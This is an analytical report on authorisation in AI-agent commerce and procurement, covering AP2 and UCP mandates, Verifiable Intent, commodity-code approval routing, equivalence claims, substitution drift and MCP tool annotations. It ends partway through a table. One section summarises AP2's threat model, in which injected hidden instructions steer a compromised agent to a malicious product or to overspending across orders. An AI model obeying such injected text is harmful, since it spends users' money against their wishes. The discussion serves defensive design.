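This division makes more sense from the merchant's side. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is an open protocol for carts and orders that can carry AP2 mandates. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026) describes the Checkout Mandate as protecting the business and the Payment Mandate as protecting the funds. A merchant that fears a customer will later deny an order has good reason to check the Checkout Mandate carefully. The same check protects the user less when the merchant's own listing is wrong.

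According to the documentation, a merchant can also act as a credential provider, in which case it would check the payment limits as well as the items. A merchant may instead hand its item check to a technology provider, but that provider would work from the same merchant-signed checkout. The documentation also suggests that the buyer's side could use ordinary code to inspect each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. This code would detect that the agent had put the wrong ID in the cart, but it would still identify the product only by the merchant's ID.

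### Shoes and socks

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines how the merchant must compare a checkout with the user's list. In its example, the user wants one pair of shoes in either of two styles, and one pair of socks. The mandate has two entries:

- shoes, quantity 1: "Red Style" (BAB1234) or "Blue Style" (FAF1234);
- socks, quantity 1: "The Best Socks" (QRT1234).

A product matches an entry if its ID is on that entry's list. The checkout must fill every entry in the right quantity, contain nothing else, and not count any product twice.

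The specification suggests treating this test as a maximum-flow problem, which means finding the most that can pass through a network whose links have limited capacity. The merchant's program adds a link from a starting point (the "source") to each entry, with a capacity equal to the quantity the user wants. It adds another from each product in the checkout to an end point (the "sink"), with a capacity equal to the quantity in the cart. It also adds a link of unlimited capacity from an entry to a product if the product's ID is on the entry's list.

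Let qᵢ be the quantity that entry i requires and nⱼ the number of units of product j in the checkout. The checkout passes if

maximum flow = Σqᵢ = Σnⱼ

The first equality means that the products fill every entry, and the second means that nothing is left over. The first five carts below come from the specification, and the sixth is an added example.

| Products in the checkout | Units required | Units in the checkout | Maximum flow | Result |
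|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red shoes, socks | 2 | 2 | 2 | Permitted |
| Blue shoes, socks | 2 | 2 | 2 | Permitted |
| Red shoes, blue shoes | 2 | 2 | 1 | Refused |
| Red shoes | 2 | 1 | 1 | Refused |
| Socks | 2 | 1 | 1 | Refused |
| Red shoes, blue shoes, socks | 2 | 3 | 2 | Refused |

The matching method matters when two entries accept some of the same items. Suppose one entry accepts red or blue shoes, another accepts only red, and the cart holds one red pair and one blue pair. A program that assigns the red pair to the first entry has only the blue pair left for the second, so it would wrongly refuse the order. A maximum-flow calculation would assign the blue pair to the first entry and the red pair to the second.

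If the merchant adds a separate item, such as a $15 warranty, the cart has one unit too many and fails the line-item rule. That rule contains no prices, however, so only the limit in the Payment Mandate constrains tax, delivery and price rises.

The agent can also conceal options it does not use. When it buys the red shoes, it need not reveal that the user would have accepted blue ones. The merchant then learns less about what the mandate allows, which makes it harder for the merchant to fit its catalogue to what agents may buy.

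### What the signatures prove

In the notation used for the office catalogue, l(x) is now a product ID, and A is the set of IDs that the user approved. Listing a software subscription under "office supplies" no longer has any effect, because the subscription's ID is not in A. But the merchant still controls l. According to AP2, the ID "will often be the SKU" (stock-keeping unit), the number a shop uses to track its own inventory.

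An ID list lets the merchant decide which product each stock number refers to, whereas Hardy's capabilities refer to the file itself. The checkout would still match the mandate if a shop reused BAB1234 for next season's shoe, cut the number of sheets in a pack of paper without changing its stock number, or attached a stock number to the wrong listing by mistake.

The rule compares only IDs, so the title would not stop such a purchase. In the specification's sample, the user approves "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", while the merchant's checkout has a longer title that adds the size, women's 9. The order passes because the ID is the same in both. This difference is harmless because the ID already includes the size, but the order would also pass if the checkout title described a different product, such as a handbag.

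The signatures show that the Trusted Surface's signer vouched for the user's consent to these limits, that the merchant offered this checkout, that the agent accepted it, and that the payment was only for this checkout. Changing the price or the item list after signing would break the match with the hash. The signatures give no evidence that the goods in the warehouse fit the description.

*A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (Sfiris, 2026) similarly argues that a message in a shopping protocol can be valid in form while its commercial premise is false or out of date. In Sfiris's comparison, AP2 represents the user's authorisation but does not establish whether the checkout is still valid or whether stock and policy information is current, so the merchant needs its own system to check these.

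Sfiris built such a system and tested it on eight invented scenarios. In seven of them, the system permitted an action before a relevant fact changed, such as the price, the stock level or the user's spending authority, and then refused to proceed until it had made a fresh decision. This would help an honest merchant whose data had gone stale, but not a buyer whose merchant had recorded the wrong product to begin with, because the design assumes that the merchant's databases are sound.

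### Product categories and doubtful cases

Version 0.2 has no constraint for product categories. It defines two constraints on the checkout, one for merchants and one for line items. It defines eight on the payment: the payee, the payment method, the payment initiation service, the amount, a total budget, how often the agent may pay, the date of payment, and a link to the matching Checkout Mandate.

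A user who wants "ordinary office supplies" therefore has to approve a list of IDs, which the shopping agent drafts under AP2. If the agent includes everything the supplier files under office supplies, the supplier's label influences the mandate before anyone signs it. The $900 subscription could appear on the Trusted Surface as one of forty titles. The user can strike it out, which the category rule did not allow, but only if they notice it.

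Some requests are hard to express as IDs. For example, the documentation describes a user who asks an agent to buy two concert tickets in the user's absence, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The existing constraints cover the number of tickets and the price, but they can cover "close to the main stage" only if the agent can list the ID of every acceptable seat before the tickets go on sale.

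Developers can add new kinds of constraint to AP2. They must give each one a unique type name, define its fields, state which fields the agent may conceal, and specify the algorithm that evaluates it. For example, a category constraint might contain the allowed category "office supplies", a reference to a taxonomy, and the rule that every item in the checkout must belong to that category.

The algorithm would then need to get each item's category from somewhere, most obviously the checkout. AP2 leaves the checkout's contents to protocols such as UCP, and the items in UCP's sample have an ID, a title and a price but no category. If a future version added a category field, the merchant would fill it in, sign it and evaluate it. A supplier that listed its subscription under office supplies would check its own label against the user's rule and approve the sale.

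If the constraint were in the Payment Mandate, the credential provider would run the check. It cannot see the items, so it could test only facts about the seller, such as the merchant category code. A third option is an algorithm that accepts only labels signed by an independent body, much as an industry group maintains the product list for US health spending accounts. The merchant would still run the check, but it could no longer choose the result, provided that the label applied to the product it shipped.

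A new constraint would at least fail safely, because AP2 requires a party that does not recognise a constraint to treat it as unmet. A merchant with old software would therefore refuse an order that carried a category rule. If the software skipped unfamiliar rules instead, the agent could buy from any category.

The purchase can still go ahead after such a refusal. A party that does not recognise a constraint, or cannot tell whether the checkout meets it, returns an error called `unresolved_constraint`. The agent can then bring the user back to approve the exact checkout on the Trusted Surface, or send the user through an ordinary online checkout. This is a form of the "confirm first" option from the study by Shimizu and colleagues. A different error, `invalid_mandate`, applies when the mandate does not allow the order, and it is final.

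The merchant or the credential provider decides whether a case is doubtful. According to the AP2 documentation, a merchant can bring the user back into the transaction if it is unsure that it can meet the request, for example because the mandate does not name a specific stock number. A merchant worried about disputed payments might do so readily, but every interruption risks losing the sale. A merchant that is confident in its own wrong label would see no reason to involve the user.

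### Mastercard's draft and the racket

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes a similar format, which is still a draft (version 0.1). Mastercard developed it with Google to be compatible with AP2 and introduced it in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*.

The format uses three layers of signed credentials when an agent buys on its own. A credential provider issues the user a credential that lasts about a year. The user then uses it to sign limits for the agent, which are valid for between 24 hours and 30 days. When the agent buys something, it signs two records that last about five minutes and are linked by a shared hash. One gives the card network the payment details, and the other gives the merchant the checkout. A merchant can therefore have up to 30 days to change what a product ID refers to, compared with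 one hour under the mandate in AP2's sample.

Verifiable Intent distinguishes machine-checkable limits from descriptions. Software verifies the amount, payee and merchant at the time of purchase. The product's name, brand, colour and size are included for information.

Mastercard's example of a task for an agent is "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Suppose the user wants a full-size racket. Checks on only the amount and merchant would reject a $320 racket and accept a $210 full-size racket with $12 worth of balls. They would also accept a $60 child's racket with the same balls, or a $280 tennis bag with no racket.

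A list of allowed products could exclude the bag. Mastercard's overview includes such lists among the limits that the user signs, but not among those that software verifies during the purchase, so it is unclear from the overview how strictly a merchant must apply them. Even a strict check would probably rely on the merchant's identifiers, as AP2's does.

The separation accurately reflects the limits of software, which can reliably check whether $222 is less than $300 but not whether an item is "full-size", because that depends on what the seller means by the term. A user who sees "full-size" in a signed mandate may still assume that somebody will enforce it.

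Secondary accounts can add to the confusion. Digital Applied's *Mastercard Verifiable Intent*, a marketing page, lists "allowed merchant categories" among the limits in these credentials. Mastercard's overview lists approved merchants and payees but no merchant categories. A company that relied on the marketing page might believe that its agent could not buy from a casino when the mandate only capped the price.

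### Whose claims count

Under UCP, the protocol that can carry AP2 mandates, a merchant may use a buyer's "context", such as a stated location, to choose a language or show relevant products. But UCP defines context as "not authoritative data", and the merchant has to apply its policies and decide eligibility at checkout, from the binding details of the transaction. If a shopper claims to live in one country and then enters a delivery address in another, the address takes precedence.

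The protocol is even stricter about "signals", the data that a shopping platform sends to help a merchant detect abuse. The platform must have observed what it reports directly or have an independently verifiable attestation from a third party, and it must not send the buyer's own claims as signals.

The extension sets no comparable rule for what merchants tell buyers. The merchant writes each item's title and ID and signs them. Before the user approves the purchase, the platform verifies the signature, which shows who wrote the listing and that nobody has altered it since. Before completing the order, the merchant confirms its own signature on the checkout inside the mandate and compares the ID, totals and items with its current record of the order. This protects the merchant against an agent that lowers the price, but the merchant is comparing its record of the product with another copy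 of the same record.

Even quantities depend on the merchant. Under UCP, the merchant sets the increment in which it sells each item, and the quantity in the order counts those increments. If a shop sells cable in increments of 10 metres, a quantity of 2 means 20 metres. An AP2 mandate for a quantity of 2 therefore limits the purchase only if the user knew the size of the increment.

Buyers' claims and product descriptions are treated differently for a practical reason. Merchants lose money when buyers lie to get a discount or avoid a restriction, and they can check many buyers' claims against an address or an account. Buyers have no similar record for checking product claims. Applying the rule for signals to product descriptions would require a third party to attest to what is in the box, which may be feasible for medicines or branded electronics but would be expensive for a small shop with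 thousands of products.

UCP's extension, which predates AP2 version 0.2 by a few weeks, mainly describes purchases that the user confirms. Without the extension, UCP's *Checkout Capability* requires the user to complete the checkout by hand. A user who sees "child's racket" on the final screen can cancel the order, but a user who is absent has to rely on the ID.

### Standards under development

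According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, the FIDO Alliance announced two projects on agents on 28 April 2026. A new authentication working group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is studying how people can securely delegate actions to agents. A payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is developing specifications for purchases by agents. The Alliance describes AP2 and Mastercard's contribution as the initial foundation for the payments work, so the rules in version 0.2 may change.

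Much of this effort concerns who authorised a purchase. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, says the unresolved question is who or what is behind an agent's transaction, and how anyone would confirm it. Even a standard that fully resolved this could leave the merchant to decide what a stock number means.

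EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents. It would let the parties to a card payment find out what the user authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The card issuer could then compare the payment with the user's instructions instead of leaving that to the merchant. But to check that the product matched those instructions, the issuer would also need a description of what was sold, probably from the merchant.

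Individuals have submitted related proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Borthwick and Msebenzi propose a family of constraints named `environment.*` on conditions outside the transaction, such as whether a venue is open or whether the payment account has money in it. They use Verifiable Intent as their reference format, and a later draft allows other mandate formats to adopt the family. Another proposal, *AGTP Merchant Identity and Agentic Commerce Binding* (2026), would let an agent verify a merchant's identity before buying and return a specific error when it could not. This would help against impostors, but not against a genuine shop that mislabels its products.

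### The designers' reply

AP2's security analysis assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every language model involved as a potential attacker. It lists "Manipulated Discovery" as a threat, in which hidden instructions lead the agent to pick a bad or malicious product. Against this, it relies on the merchant's signature to protect the offer from tampering and on the user's constraints to limit the damage. In the sample purchase, a compromised agent could spend at most $200 per payment, at one merchant, within an hour. But the sample mandate sets no total budget, so the agent could spend more by using it for several orders. AP2 lists this threat separately, as "Double Spend". The main safeguard is a rule that the agent's own software must not sign a second order until it has a receipt rejecting the first. The credential provider, the card network and the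 payment processor may refuse overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to.

Exact item lists also remove much of the judgement that made the category rule fail. In the invented office catalogue, a mandate that lists by ID the six products the manager would accept, one of each, would permit a $185 order. E equals I for that order, without the category rule's overreach or wrongful refusals.

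The agent can draft the list, but the user still has to approve it. Approving a repeat order of familiar products takes little effort. Approving a list for a request such as "whatever the office needs this month" may take so much that the user prefers a loose rule with a low spending limit.

The reply also relies on signed records. If a dispute arises, the card network can compare what the user approved with what the merchant sold. AP2 requires anyone verifying the evidence to repeat the merchant's checks on the saved mandate and checkout. A merchant that ignored the list and sold socks to a user who had asked only for shoes would leave proof against itself in a document it had signed. This gives merchants a reason to check properly, even though nobody else checks the items during the purchase.

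If a merchant had attached the right ID to the wrong product, repeating the checks would not expose the error, because the IDs would match again. But the mandate contains the title the user approved and the checkout contains the title the merchant signed, so a person comparing the two would notice if "Red Style" had become a handbag. If the titles agree and the box contains something else, the records show what the merchant promised, and the user has to prove what arrived. Someone must also have kept the records, because version 0.2 leaves storage and retrieval to later work and provides no automatic way to fetch a Checkout Mandate from the merchant or the agent.

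## "Equivalent" and "commercial" goods in automated procurement

Many companies and public bodies buy routine goods through software that uses a product's category and price to determine who must approve an order. The category often comes from the supplier's catalogue. An AI agent that orders through such software is subject to the same approval rules. Buyers also rely on two broader labels. A seller can offer a product as "equivalent" to the one requested, and a US defence office can treat an item as "commercial" because another office already has.

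### How a code routes an order

The categories are commodity codes, numbers that stand for kinds of goods and services. One widely used set is the United Nations Standard Products and Services Code (UNSPSC), which adds two digits for each level of detail. Oracle's *Working with Market Codes* gives the example of ballpoint pens, which have an eight-digit code. The first six digits stand for writing instruments, the first four for office supplies, and the first two for office equipment, accessories and supplies. The UN Development Programme has overseen changes to the codes since January 2025, according to Dublin Core, an organisation that develops standards for describing data. ECLASS is a similar system, common in European industry.

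Different parties assign the codes. Unite's *Classification systems*, a guide for sellers on a European business marketplace, tells suppliers to enter ECLASS codes in their catalogue files. Amazon Business classifies the products on its marketplace, and its customers can use the codes in their purchasing policies. A buyer's employees can also choose or change a code. Louisiana State University's guide *Workday UNSPSC Commodity Codes* advises staff to double-check codes even when a supplier's catalogue has filled them in.

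The buyer's software may then translate the supplier's code into the buyer's own category. SAP Ariba's *How does the commodity code map lookup work* describes a purchasing system that first looks for a category matching all eight digits of the code, then the first six, then four, then two. If the system finds no match, it enters "Not Assigned", and the user can still submit the order.

The request then goes through approval rules, which SAP's *Understanding Approval Rule Basics* describes as if/then statements. For example, if a request contains an item with a certain commodity code, the facilities manager must approve it, and if the total exceeds $100,000, the finance department must approve it. A rule whose condition is not met adds no approver. Once all required approvers have agreed, the system sends a purchase order to the supplier, according to SAP's *Understanding Approval Process*.

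Suppose the office with the purchasing agent has two such rules. The IT manager must approve anything in the "software" category, and the finance department must approve any order above $5,000. The agent orders the $900 subscription.

| Supplier's code | Office's category | Approver added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with 4323 (software) | Software | IT manager | The order waits for the manager |
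| Begins with 4412 (office supplies) | Office supplies | None | The order goes straight to the supplier |
| A code the office has not mapped | Not Assigned | None | The order goes straight to the supplier |

The product and price are the same in all three rows. The rule applies only to items marked as software, so an unmapped code has the same effect as a harmless one. Under AP2, by contrast, a constraint counts as unmet if the merchant's software does not recognise it.

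Buyers can close this gap by mapping every code at least at the two-digit level, as SAP Ariba recommends, and by requesting a check that blocks orders marked "Not Assigned". Some unmapped items fail before an order is placed. SAP warns suppliers that these codes will fail to load from a catalogue and may cause an error when a shopping cart comes back from the supplier's website.

A code can also lose digits between the supplier's system and the buyer's. SAP's *Commodity code on PunchOut item is incorrect/missing* describes an item with code 53131609 on the supplier's site that arrived in the buyer's system as 5313. Such a loss could remove an approver. University of Delaware's *UD Exchange Commodity Workflow*, a table of codes and approvers, sends 3D printers, code 23261507, to the safety office. If the code arrived as 2326, a rule that required all eight digits would not apply. Delaware's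 rule for software is harder to avoid by accident because every IT code goes to the IT office. The $900 subscription would skip that review only if it had a non-IT code.

Some purchasing systems rely on the person placing the order to classify it. Under Indiana University's *Automatic Purchase Orders (APOs)* (2019), a procedure revised in February 2025, orders under $50,000 skip the purchasing department unless they include restricted items, although the buyer's own department still reviews them. Commodity codes trigger some restrictions automatically, but the requester must mark orders for software and most gift cards as restricted. An agent that filled in this form would be classifying its own order. Boston University's *Commodity Codes* page, by contrast, lists gift cards among the items that go to a specialist approver if the order has the right code.

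Where a buyer finds an item can matter as much as its code. UC Davis' *Automatic Purchase Order (APO) Limit* sets a general limit of $10,000 for orders that skip the procurement office, but raises it to $50,000 for items in the university's catalogues, because staff have already negotiated those catalogues. A $20,000 microscope would need the office's review if the buyer described it on a form, but not if a supplier had listed it in one of those catalogues.

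Revising the taxonomy can also change the result. The University of Massachusetts' *Commodity Code Harmony* told staff that its new code structure might add or remove approvers. In the notation used earlier, E changes for everyone who buys through the system, even if nobody intended to change anyone's authority.

Organisations accept these risks because approvals take time. An agent that can find pens in seconds saves little time if the order then waits days for approval. At the US Postal Service, nearly 70% of orders were for $250 or less, and they took more than three days to approve. USPS's *New Simplified Approval Chain for eBuyPlus Requisitions between $0.01 and $250* (2024) announced that such orders would need one approver instead of three.

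Companies have published little about how purchasing agents use commodity codes. The consultancy Thoughtworks describes an April 2026 experiment in which the company Andon Labs gave an agent a shop lease, $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. The agent bought stock and hired staff without any document defining its authority. Thoughtworks recommends a written mandate, such as "Autonomously source and procure eco-friendly office supplies within Western Europe", and its example also requires a person to approve any negotiation above $10,000. Below that amount, the agent's authority would depend on what counts as "eco-friendly" and "office supplies", and both labels could come from suppliers.

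### How often the codes are wrong

There appears to be no published general error rate for the codes that suppliers assign. The closest evidence is about the categories in an online shop and the codes that government buyers choose.

*Large e-retailer image dataset for visual search and product classification* (2019) describes a French retailer's catalogue of about 7 million products, most of them from nearly 10,000 independent sellers. Each product's category was based on its text description, and the paper's sample checks found about 10% of products in the wrong category.

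Errors can be much more common within a single category. Brazilian officials had to choose one of 560 classes for each new kind of good the government bought. Between 1999 and 2015 they classified 30,774 goods as wheeled vehicles, but 17,469 of these (57%) cost less than 1,000 reais, then about $250. *Using SVM to pre-classify government purchases* (2016) found from the product descriptions that officials had often put spare parts in the vehicle class. These errors also made later checks harder, because auditors could not judge whether a vehicle's price was normal by comparing it with the prices of parts such as brake pads.

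An overall error rate does not show how many approvals go wrong. If a supplier files a pen under pencils, the order probably still goes to the same approver, but if it files software under office supplies, the IT manager may never see the order. *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, distinguishes plausible errors that switch a product to a neighbouring category from those that switch it to one that is too broad or too narrow. In both cases the wrong value still has a valid format, so software that checks only whether a code exists would accept it.

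An agent could classify the product itself instead of relying on the supplier's code. Singh and Diao (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models For Optimized Item Categorization using UNSPSC Taxonomy*, tested this with GPT-4 on a sample of 50,000 entries from California's state purchase orders. At best, the model matched the recorded eight-digit code for 11% of items and the two-digit segment for 55%. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may do much better. Some of the recorded codes may also have been wrong, so a mismatch was not necessarily the model's error. The gap between the two figures suggests that approval rules based on broad segments are less sensitive to labelling errors, although each segment covers more kinds of product.

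In Georgia, certain commodity codes exempt a state purchase from competitive bidding. The Georgia State Purchasing Division's *Audit of Exempt Purchases* (2025) covered all 509 exempt orders of at least $25,000 from one month, worth $214.0 million. Of these, 261, worth $89.2 million, were exempt because of their commodity code. The auditors found no sign that agencies were using exemptions to avoid bidding.

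The other 248 orders needed a written reason, and 27 of them (11%) gave no valid one. Eight cited a commodity code, but two of the eight cited only codes that were not on the exempt list. Another 146 claimed an exemption for services from non-profit organisations. The auditors report that they verified these purchases as services, but the only evidence they describe is the orders' service codes. If an agency had bought furniture under a service code, checking the code would not have exposed the error.

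### Who decides that a product is equivalent

A commodity code places a product in a category, whereas a claim of equivalence compares it with a specific product. US government buyers can ask for a named brand "or equal". The standard clause, *Brand Name or Equal* (1999), was still in use in July 2026, although the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* proposals that summer are part of a wider rewrite of federal buying rules.

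The clause works as follows:

1. The buyer names a product and lists the physical, functional or performance characteristics that an equal product must have.
2. The seller proposes an alternative. It must identify the make and model, supply descriptive material such as drawings, and clearly mark any changes it plans to make to the product.
3. The contracting officer, the official responsible for the purchase, decides whether the alternative is equal.

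A seller must supply the named brand unless it clearly states that it is offering an alternative, which prevents silent substitution. But the officer may judge the alternative from the seller's own material and other reasonably available information, and does not have to look for more. An agent doing the officer's job under the same rule could compare every line of a brochure with the list of required characteristics and still accept a product that lacks them, because the brochure was wrong.

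The buyer's list of required characteristics matters just as much. Suppose the office asks for a brand of toner or its equal and requires two things: the toner must fit the office's printer and print at least 3,000 pages. A seller offers a cheaper cartridge that does both but smudges on glossy paper. The seller's label of "equal" is correct because the cartridge meets both requirements, even though the manager would not have wanted a cartridge that smudges.

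Under the US Justice Department's version of the clause, in FindLaw's *Brand-name or equal*, officials disregard any changes a bidder proposes after the bids are opened. A seller therefore cannot wait to see competing bids and then adjust its product to qualify.

The European Union's 2014 directive on public procurement uses equivalence to protect competing sellers. Article 42 generally forbids public buyers to specify a brand. As an exception, they may name one when they cannot otherwise describe what they need precisely enough, but they must then add "or equivalent". When a specification refers to a technical standard, a bidder can offer a different solution and prove by any appropriate means, such as test reports or certificates from independent bodies, that the solution meets the requirements in an equivalent way. The buyer evaluates the evidence, but may not reject a bid for departing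 from the standard once the bidder has proved equivalence.

The EU rule therefore deliberately widens the range of acceptable products. A public buyer's agent that accepted only the exact product number in its instructions, as an AP2 item list requires, could wrongly exclude a bidder. An agent that accepted every claim of equivalence would let in products that are not equivalent. Under both sets of rules, the buyer decides whether the product a seller proposes qualifies, so a public body that automates the decision needs a way to test the seller's evidence.

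An agent that tests equivalence by matching part numbers can accept a different product or reject an identical one. *The Processes FAS Uses to Ensure It Awards and Collects Accurate Product* (2026), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the General Services Administration (GSA), gives examples from GSA's product data that could lead to both errors. GSA negotiates contracts that other US agencies buy from. One manufacturer uses the part number 710W for sanding discs of several sizes, and a contractor sold the 3-inch disc for $20.75 and the 8-inch disc for $86.43. The agent could therefore buy a disc of the wrong size at four times the price. GSA's catalogue also listed a single Gerber multi-tool under six different part numbers, so the agent might reject an identical product.

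### Substitutions that drift

When an item in an online supermarket order is out of stock, the person who packs the order picks a replacement. Customers can usually decide in advance whether to accept replacements, and some services let them name a particular one. A customer who allows any replacement lets the shop decide what counts as "equivalent", but can often return the item or claim a refund. An agent that manages the weekly order might accept a replacement without asking the customer, and then treat it as the household's usual product the following week.

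AI search tools also tend to make mistakes that look like reasonable substitutes. *RPTune* (2026) tested a system that uses a language model to find products in merchants' catalogues, with 700 queries across seven merchants and ten trials of each. Only 0.1% of the wrong answers were product identifiers missing from the catalogue, so a program that only checked that the product existed would have missed almost all of the errors. In 8.1% of the errors, the system chose the right product in the wrong version. This figure was 27.2% at a merchant that sells most of its products in several pack sizes.

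Small differences can add up when each substitute becomes the standard for the next. Suppose a rule accepts an equivalent product that costs at most a fraction r more than the last one. If the original price is p₀, the price after n substitutions can be as high as

pₙ = p₀(1 + r)ⁿ

If each substitute can cost up to 10% more than the item it replaces, three substitutions can raise the price by up to 33.1% (1.1³ = 1.331), and eight can more than double it.

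The effect is larger if a second feature drifts as well. In the invented example below, the rule also lets each pack of paper contain up to 10% fewer sheets than the previous one.

| Purchase | Price | Sheets | Price per 100 sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $10.00 | 1,000 | $1.00 |
| First substitute | $11.00 | 900 | $1.22 |
| Second substitute | $12.10 | 810 | $1.49 |
| Third substitute | $13.31 | 729 | $1.83 |

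Each purchase follows the rule, but the office ends up paying about 83% more per sheet. An auditor who compared each pack only with the previous one would find no violation. This can happen without any supplier planning it, when products go out of stock and the agent picks the nearest available replacement each time.

The office could prevent the drift by comparing every substitute with the original. The agent could then pay no more than $11 and accept no fewer than 900 sheets, so it would refuse the second substitute. But if paper prices rose everywhere, a limit based on an old price would eventually block every purchase. The office would then need a new baseline, and having a person set it deliberately would be safer than letting the agent reset it with each order.

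The "or equal" clause has a fixed baseline within one purchase, since every seller must meet the same published characteristics. This protection weakens if an official writes the next request around the product the office last bought. A product that would have failed the first request could then meet the second.

### Equivalence ratings for medicines

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which prescription medicines are equivalent and publishes its ratings in a list called the Orange Book. To be rated therapeutically equivalent, a generic medicine must have the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form and route of administration as the reference product. It must also be bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbs the active ingredient at a similar rate and to a similar extent.

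The manufacturer still supplies the evidence, usually from a study that compares its product with the reference product. In a standard study, researchers measure the drug in volunteers' blood and calculate the ratio between the two products for total exposure and for peak concentration. The 90% confidence interval for each ratio must fall between 80% and 125%. The FDA reviews the results and assigns the rating, a code that begins with A if it considers the products therapeutically equivalent and with B if it does not.

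Pharmacists can use these ratings when state law lets them replace a brand-name drug with a generic, though doctors can generally forbid the replacement for a particular patient. A pharmacy's purchasing agent could look up a product's rating instead of relying on the seller's claim. The rating does not cover price, so the agent would need a separate price limit.

The FDA's method also limits drift, because a manufacturer compares its generic with a designated reference product. A generic does not qualify merely because it resembles another generic. Some medicines have several reference products that are not equivalent to one another. In those cases the FDA adds a number to the code, and a product rated AB1 is not interchangeable with one rated only AB2.

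This system is expensive, but it is possible because a medicine's active ingredient and its concentration in the blood can be measured, and it is worth the expense because a bad substitution can injure someone. Few buyers would pay for comparable studies of toner or copy paper. For those products, the seller's description, perhaps with a certificate from a testing laboratory, is often the best evidence available.

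### Commercial status that passes from one purchase to the next

US government offices can use simpler procedures to buy "commercial" products, roughly those of a kind that private customers also buy. The reasoning is that an ordinary market already puts pressure on the price. Sellers of these products do not have to provide certified cost or pricing data, the detailed figures that the government otherwise requires for many large negotiated contracts. Classifying a product as commercial therefore reduces the pricing information the buyer receives.

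At the Defense Department, a contracting officer decides whether a product qualifies as commercial and must justify the decision in a memo within 30 days of awarding the contract. Under the law as of April 2026, given in PolicyRisk's *Commercial Product and Commercial Service Determinations by Department of Defense*, a contract that used commercial procedures counts as a determination that later buyers of the same product can rely on. The earlier decision does not count if no Defense Department contracting officer made or approved it, or if a senior procurement official declares in writing that commercial procedures are no longer appropriate.

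The rule exists to avoid repeated work. Thompson Hine's *DoD Allows Contracts for Products or Services Using FAR Part 12*, a law firm's note on the department's regulation, predicts that it will spare contractors from proving commercial status again. Redstone GCI's *Finally Prior FAR 12 Contract Commercial Item Determination for the Most Part*, from a consultancy that advises contractors, makes the same argument but adds that officers must still research the market, especially to support their price analysis.

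Suppose one office buys a pump that its maker also sells to airlines. The officer examines the airline sales and records the pump as commercial. Four years later another office needs the same pump, but the airlines have switched to a newer model and the military is now the only customer. The pump keeps its commercial label even though the sales that justified it have ended. By law, the second office can still require the maker to supply enough information to show that the price is reasonable, whatever the maker supplied before, but someone there must notice that the information is needed.

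Removing the label takes more authority than relying on it, so a contracting officer who doubts an earlier decision that a product is commercial cannot simply disregard it. Once the department has bought a product as commercial, it generally may not go back to ordinary negotiated procedures unless the head of the contracting activity finds in writing that the commercial procedures were improper, or a senior procurement official finds in writing that they are no longer appropriate.

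In 2024 Congress widened the rule to cover subcontracts, products without part numbers, and products with minor modifications. Small changes could therefore add up, as they do with substitutions. If an office buys a slightly modified pump under commercial procedures, that contract can then support the purchase of a pump with further modifications. The rule sets no limit on the total change, so the last pump might differ considerably from the one the airlines bought. A senior official could stop the process, but would have to notice it first.

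The record of a decision does not always include the reasons for it. Department guidance in *PGI 212.102 Applicability* lets officers presume that an earlier determination still applies. It describes a shared Commercial Item Database, but instructs officers to avoid uploading proprietary information, which could include the seller's evidence on price. A separate defence buying directive, *Acquisition of Commercial Products and Commercial Services*, refers to a stored item record that may already indicate whether a product is commercial. Purchasing software could read that field instantly, but a person would have to investigate to find out whether the airlines still bought the pump.

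The GSA audit shows what can happen when many buyers rely on one office's decision about price, although it did not examine defence offices' commercial determinations. Under federal rules, agencies that buy through GSA's contracts do not have to judge for themselves whether prices are reasonable. They bought $11.2 billion of products this way in the 2024 fiscal year. GSA's officers judge the prices with a tool that searches for the same manufacturer and part number in government catalogues, commercial data and reports of past sales. Contractors supply many of those part numbers.

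The auditors took 52 part numbers from the sales reports and ran them through the tool. It found prices in all the available sources for only 12 of them and no prices for nine. For 31 it returned no price from past sales, even though every number came from the sales data. For an Igloo cooler, the tool gave a median catalogue price of $63.29. When the auditors included the other part numbers that contractors had used for the same cooler, the median fell to $59.96. An officer who relied on the tool could have accepted too high a price, and every agency that bought the cooler would then have relied on that decision.

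One of GSA's safeguards compares the part numbers in a contractor's sales reports with those in that contractor's catalogue. If both contain the same wrong number, the check finds no error. When the numbers differ, GSA notifies the contractor but does not require a correction. The GSA Office of Inspector General recommended that staff also check part numbers against information from the manufacturer, and GSA's management partially agreed.

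## Tools that declare themselves read-only

AI agents act mostly by calling software tools, which might search a catalogue, read an inbox, delete a file or place an order. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol through which AI applications find and call tools run by servers. Under MCP, a tool's provider describes the tool and can add *tool annotations*, short statements about how it behaves. The provider can use one of these to mark the tool as read-only, meaning that it only reads data, and some applications let an agent use tools marked this way without asking anyone. In those applications, the provider's statement determines whether a person sees the action before it happens.

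### How a server describes a tool

When an AI application connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of the server's tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, gives an example entry for a weather tool, with a name (`get_weather`), a one-sentence description, and a schema for the input, which is a city name or zip code. An entry can also include a display title, a schema for the results, and annotations. The language model chooses a tool by reading these entries and does not see the code that will run.

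Four of the annotations describe behaviour. Each is a *hint* that the provider sets to true or false, with a default if the provider leaves it out. The Model Context Protocol project explained them in a March 2026 post, about a year after introducing them.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What an application might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
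| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, as well as add them | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Try again after a failure |
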